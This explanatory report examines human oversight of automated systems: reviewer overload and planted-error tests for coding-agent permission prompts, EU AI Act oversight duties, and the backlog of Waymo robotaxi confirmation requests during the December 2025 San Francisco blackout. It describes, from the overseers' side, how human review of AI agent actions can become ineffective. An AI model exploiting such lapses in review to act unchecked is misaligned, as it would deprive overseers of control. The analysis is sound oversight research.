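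The proposals draw on decades of research into automation in aviation and other fields. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the proposals together on coding agents, and they mention early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer might see only a handful of dangerous requests in a month, too few to show whether they are paying attention. Planting errors among the requests would give a rough measure. A reviewer who caught 18 of 20 planted errors would have an estimated catch rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers could learn to recognise the tests and skim the rest.

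*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each risk level and time period. If agents produce more requests than that, the operator must slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. FALCON handles the same problem by letting software make more of the decisions as the person tires. That is reasonable when the software is more accurate than a tired person, but it could still leave the software to make a dangerous decision of a kind it often gets wrong. Slowing the agents keeps the person's judgment available, but the agents finish less work.

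These proposals are partly compatible. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for anything that does not need human judgment, and Claude Code already lets users review a plan before auto mode takes over the individual steps. The disagreement is more about whether automation makes the remaining human reviews better or worse. Each request might get more attention if there are fewer of them, but a developer who hears from the agent only after 20 blocked actions may have lost track of what it was doing.

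Plan review is a plausible compromise because developers use their judgment while they still remember the goal, but the agent may later do something the plan did not mention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Developers can also approve a plan by accident, because the key combination that normally switches between modes approves the plan when pressed at the plan prompt.

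Neither Anthropic's data nor the proposals for redesign show which arrangement causes the least harm. A useful trial would randomly assign developers working on projects that matter to them to individual prompts, automated review, or plan review with automated checks. It would include planted errors in both plans and commands, and measure harmful actions, needless blocks and the time people spent reviewing.

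### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in some regulated products. A coding agent is not high-risk under the Act merely because it can run a dangerous command. The oversight duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

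Article 14 mainly concerns how companies design these systems. The design must let people oversee a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

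Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems, and suspend their use if they have reason to think they pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article sets a general response time, a maximum number of requests per overseer, or a default for when nobody answers. Article 14 comes closest in its rule on remote biometric identification (identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces). With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so no one may act on the match if they do not answer.

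For other high-risk systems, a regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time and colleagues, and that oversight by someone who is absent or overwhelmed is not effective. But the articles leave this to interpretation. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks contain little on whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. For example, an employer could give one person the training and authority that Article 26 requires but still send them several hundred requests a day.

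## Robotaxis waiting for remote staff in a blackout

A robotaxi waiting for an answer may be stopped in an intersection, whereas a coding agent can wait for a reply to a permission prompt without getting in anyone's way. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco led so many of its cars to request help at once that remote staff fell behind. The waiting cars held up traffic, buses and emergency crews.

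### How a car asks for confirmation

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but the software can send a question to a remote assistant when it is uncertain how to proceed. According to Waymo's *Advice not control*, assistants answer questions as they come in, but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The software can use or reject their advice. The median one-way connection delay is 150 to 250 milliseconds, so any long wait comes from a shortage of free assistants or a lost signal.

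When a traffic light has no power, Waymo's software treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits until someone answers. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that assistants usually answer promptly.

### The evening of 20 December

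A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. According to Waymo, they had little trouble at first, but at about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. That was around sunset, though Waymo did not say in its filing whether darkness lowered the software's confidence.

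The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive. Together with Waymo's filing, they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
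|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests surge |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo blocks its way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
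| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the fire crew |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo incidents than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the director of emergency management said that dispatchers had called the hotline 31 times and that one call had lasted 53 minutes. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo also delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, up from six the previous Saturday, and considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency.

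Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. There were 829 cars, so they averaged nearly two stops each. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which overstates the number of cars. Some of the stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in 63 cases people had to retrieve it.

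Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. There could still have been a severe backlog, because the crossings were spread over many hours while the surge in requests was more concentrated. The total also doesn't give a failure rate, since Waymo has not published how many crossings needed a confirmation or how long each answer took.

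### How the backlog grows

A simple queue with invented figures shows how the wait for an answer can grow to half an hour. Suppose the remote staff can clear 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. They are idle half the time, and a new request rarely waits.

A blackout then raises the number of requests to 25 a minute. The staff still clear 10 a minute, so the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 15 × 20 = 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits 300/10 = 30 minutes. If requests then fall back to 5 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 5 a minute and need another 60 minutes to clear it, so the delays last 80 minutes in total.

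On ordinary days this team would look generously staffed. When cars need help independently of each other, their requests tend to spread out. With an average of 5 requests a minute, more than 10 would arrive in only about 1% of minutes, and 25 or more would arrive less than once in a billion minutes. Those figures don't apply in a blackout, because every car in the area may need help for the same reason. Years of records from ordinary days would not reveal this problem, since they would contain only the spread-out requests.

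Real queues differ from this one in two ways. A car that is already waiting does not usually need to request help again, so the backlog cannot grow much beyond the number of cars. But waiting cars hold up other cars, which may then need help too.

### When stopping is no longer safe

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single robotaxi that can't determine whether it is safe to proceed. Other drivers can go around it, and entering an intersection at the wrong moment could kill someone. But when many robotaxis stop together, they can block a street that an ambulance needs.

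Under the earlier rule for unanswered requests, a car should proceed only if the probability of a refusal is below D/(D + H), where D is the harm from a needless stop and H is the harm from wrongly entering an intersection. Suppose H is normally 1,000 times D. The threshold is then about 0.1%. If other stalled cars have already clogged the street, one more stop might do 50 times as much harm as usual, which would raise the threshold to about 5%. A car can't calculate the threshold from its own sensors alone, because D depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

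The car can also pull over instead of crossing or standing still, and Waymo told its fleet to do that that evening. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should count as highly automated.

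### Protocol, management or fleet design

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages but had not been adapted to its much larger fleet. This fits the surge in requests but does not fully explain the hotline's failure, because the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text. At the March hearing, Waymo said that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline. If so, the same shortage of staff delayed the calls that could have identified the most harmful blockages.

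Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. By Waymo's timeline, the problems started around 5 pm, nearly an hour before it suspended service. The company may have had an even earlier warning, since the city's records show that dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm.

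Waymo told the hearing that it did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, and that it learned only in the evening that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Although one blocked street at 2:20 pm was not a clear sign of what would follow, Waymo knew by 3 pm that its own facilities had lost power. It could then have stopped accepting new riders while letting existing trips finish.

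Before Waymo had explained the incident, Smith speculated about a different cause, that Waymo treated each car as independent when it should have managed them as one system. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose five are in line at a dark signal and assistants answer requests in the order they arrive. If the front car's request came last, assistants would answer the four cars behind it first, and none of those could move. Waymo has not published how it ordered the requests. Some experts had also suspected that the cars lost their cellular connection, but Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

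These explanations can all be true. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or its ratio of remote staff to cars in operation. Those figures would help to show how much each factor contributed.

### Fewer requests or more capacity

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request help. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported from the hearing that Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there no longer need to contact an assistant at dark traffic signals. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The table applies the main remedy and two alternatives to the invented queue 20 minutes into the blackout.

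| Change | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 50 | 5 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Urgent requests (one in ten) go first | 300 | Almost none if urgent, 40 minutes otherwise |

Halving the requests works as well here as doubling the staff, and costs much less. If the cars sent 60% fewer requests, there would be no backlog. However, nobody would check the crossings for which the software would otherwise have sent a request. Whether that matters depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to go, which Waymo has not published. Even that figure would be hard to interpret if hurried assistants confirmed requests without looking closely, as many people do with coding agents. This remedy also addresses only one cause of requests, and a flood or an earthquake would create others.

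Reserve staff could help whatever the cause, including one that nobody foresaw. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce rapidly in an emergency. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, although not all the cars are on the road at once. If all 3,000 sent requests at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds (another invented figure), the last car would wait about 21 minutes. One assistant for every five cars would cut that to two and a half minutes, but would require 600 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. An operator could instead train other employees to answer requests in an emergency, provided they practise often enough to do it well.

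A priority queue reduces the harm from waiting if the operator can tell which cars need help first, such as one in front of an ambulance or at the head of a line, but it does not increase the number of requests answered. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems. Such a system depends on information from the street, so it would work poorly if dispatchers with that information could not get through.

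Suspending service is the only one of these measures that takes cars off the road. In the hypothetical queue, a suspension that cut requests back to 5 a minute after the first five minutes would leave a backlog of 75, which the staff would clear in 15 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because cars still have to cross dark intersections to get back to a depot. On 20 December, most of the reports to the city came after Waymo had suspended service. The delay is a reason to suspend early, but a company that did so at every minor power cut would strand many people needlessly.

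William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation. Waymo has since done something close to this for marked blackouts. Skipping confirmation seems reasonable at dark signals, which the cars had crossed thousands of times that day. It would be harder to defend in a situation the software had rarely encountered, where its uncertainty would be a better reason to stop.

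### Rules on response times

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened its rules four months after the blackout. According to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet if safety requires it. The emergency-response rules took effect on 1 July 2026.

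The 30-second limit applies to calls from people. The DMV's announcement includes no limit for answering requests from cars, and the December backlog began with those requests. A company could answer every call in time and still leave hundreds of cars waiting. Answering a call also does not move a car, and an order to leave a zone may not help if the cars there are stuck.

State legislators considered a staffing ratio in an early version of SB 1246, which would have required one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger cars. Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites research by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to seven of them. But that research was about continuous monitoring, and Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so it does not show how many assistants Waymo needs. The industry's trade association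 objected to fixing a ratio in law before anyone had seen how the 30-second rule worked, and legislators later dropped the ratio.

The version that became law on 30 September 2026 takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This requirement comes closest to addressing a surge, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough people to handle the sessions. If the maximum depends on how many assistants are on duty, a company could comply without hiring anyone.

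In a fleetwide emergency that may obstruct traffic or emergency crews, companies must also immediately tell local authorities where their cars are, and send technicians to any they can't recover remotely. The DMV must publish guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive. Courts can impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246* (2026) that the bill's definition of a fleetwide emergency, as it stood in June, could include problems with only a few cars. Companies might then send so many notices that they overload emergency staff, which would move the backlog from Waymo's assistants to the city's dispatchers.

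The Public Utilities Commission separately asked whether it should set a response time for passengers who contact customer support. Waymo opposed this, arguing that staffing needs would change as its fleet grew and its cars became able to handle more situations alone. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

### Fireworks and floods in 2026

Waymo's cars caused further jams in San Francisco in 2026, but for other reasons. Marking a blackout would not have helped on 4 July, when heavy traffic after the fireworks stranded dozens of them in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026).

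On 18 November, heavy rain flooded several streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. Waymo paused service at about 11 am, but several cars had already blocked traffic. The following Monday, with more storms on the way, it suspended all service in the city from 4 am, before cars could get stuck. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reported that the pause was indefinite.

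That is much closer to what Koopman recommended than the December 2025 response was. But a substation fire or an earthquake comes without the warning that forecasts give of a storm. None of these events tested whether Waymo could now handle thousands of dark signals or a surge of requests from its whole fleet.

A drill could test this without waiting for another blackout. Two months before the December outage, Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley called for emergency planning that accounts for remote assistants being overwhelmed. Their paper, as quoted by Smart Cities Dive, proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A regulator could, for instance, have Waymo send its assistants several hundred test requests within a few minutes while city dispatchers called the hotline, and measure how long the last car and the last caller waited.
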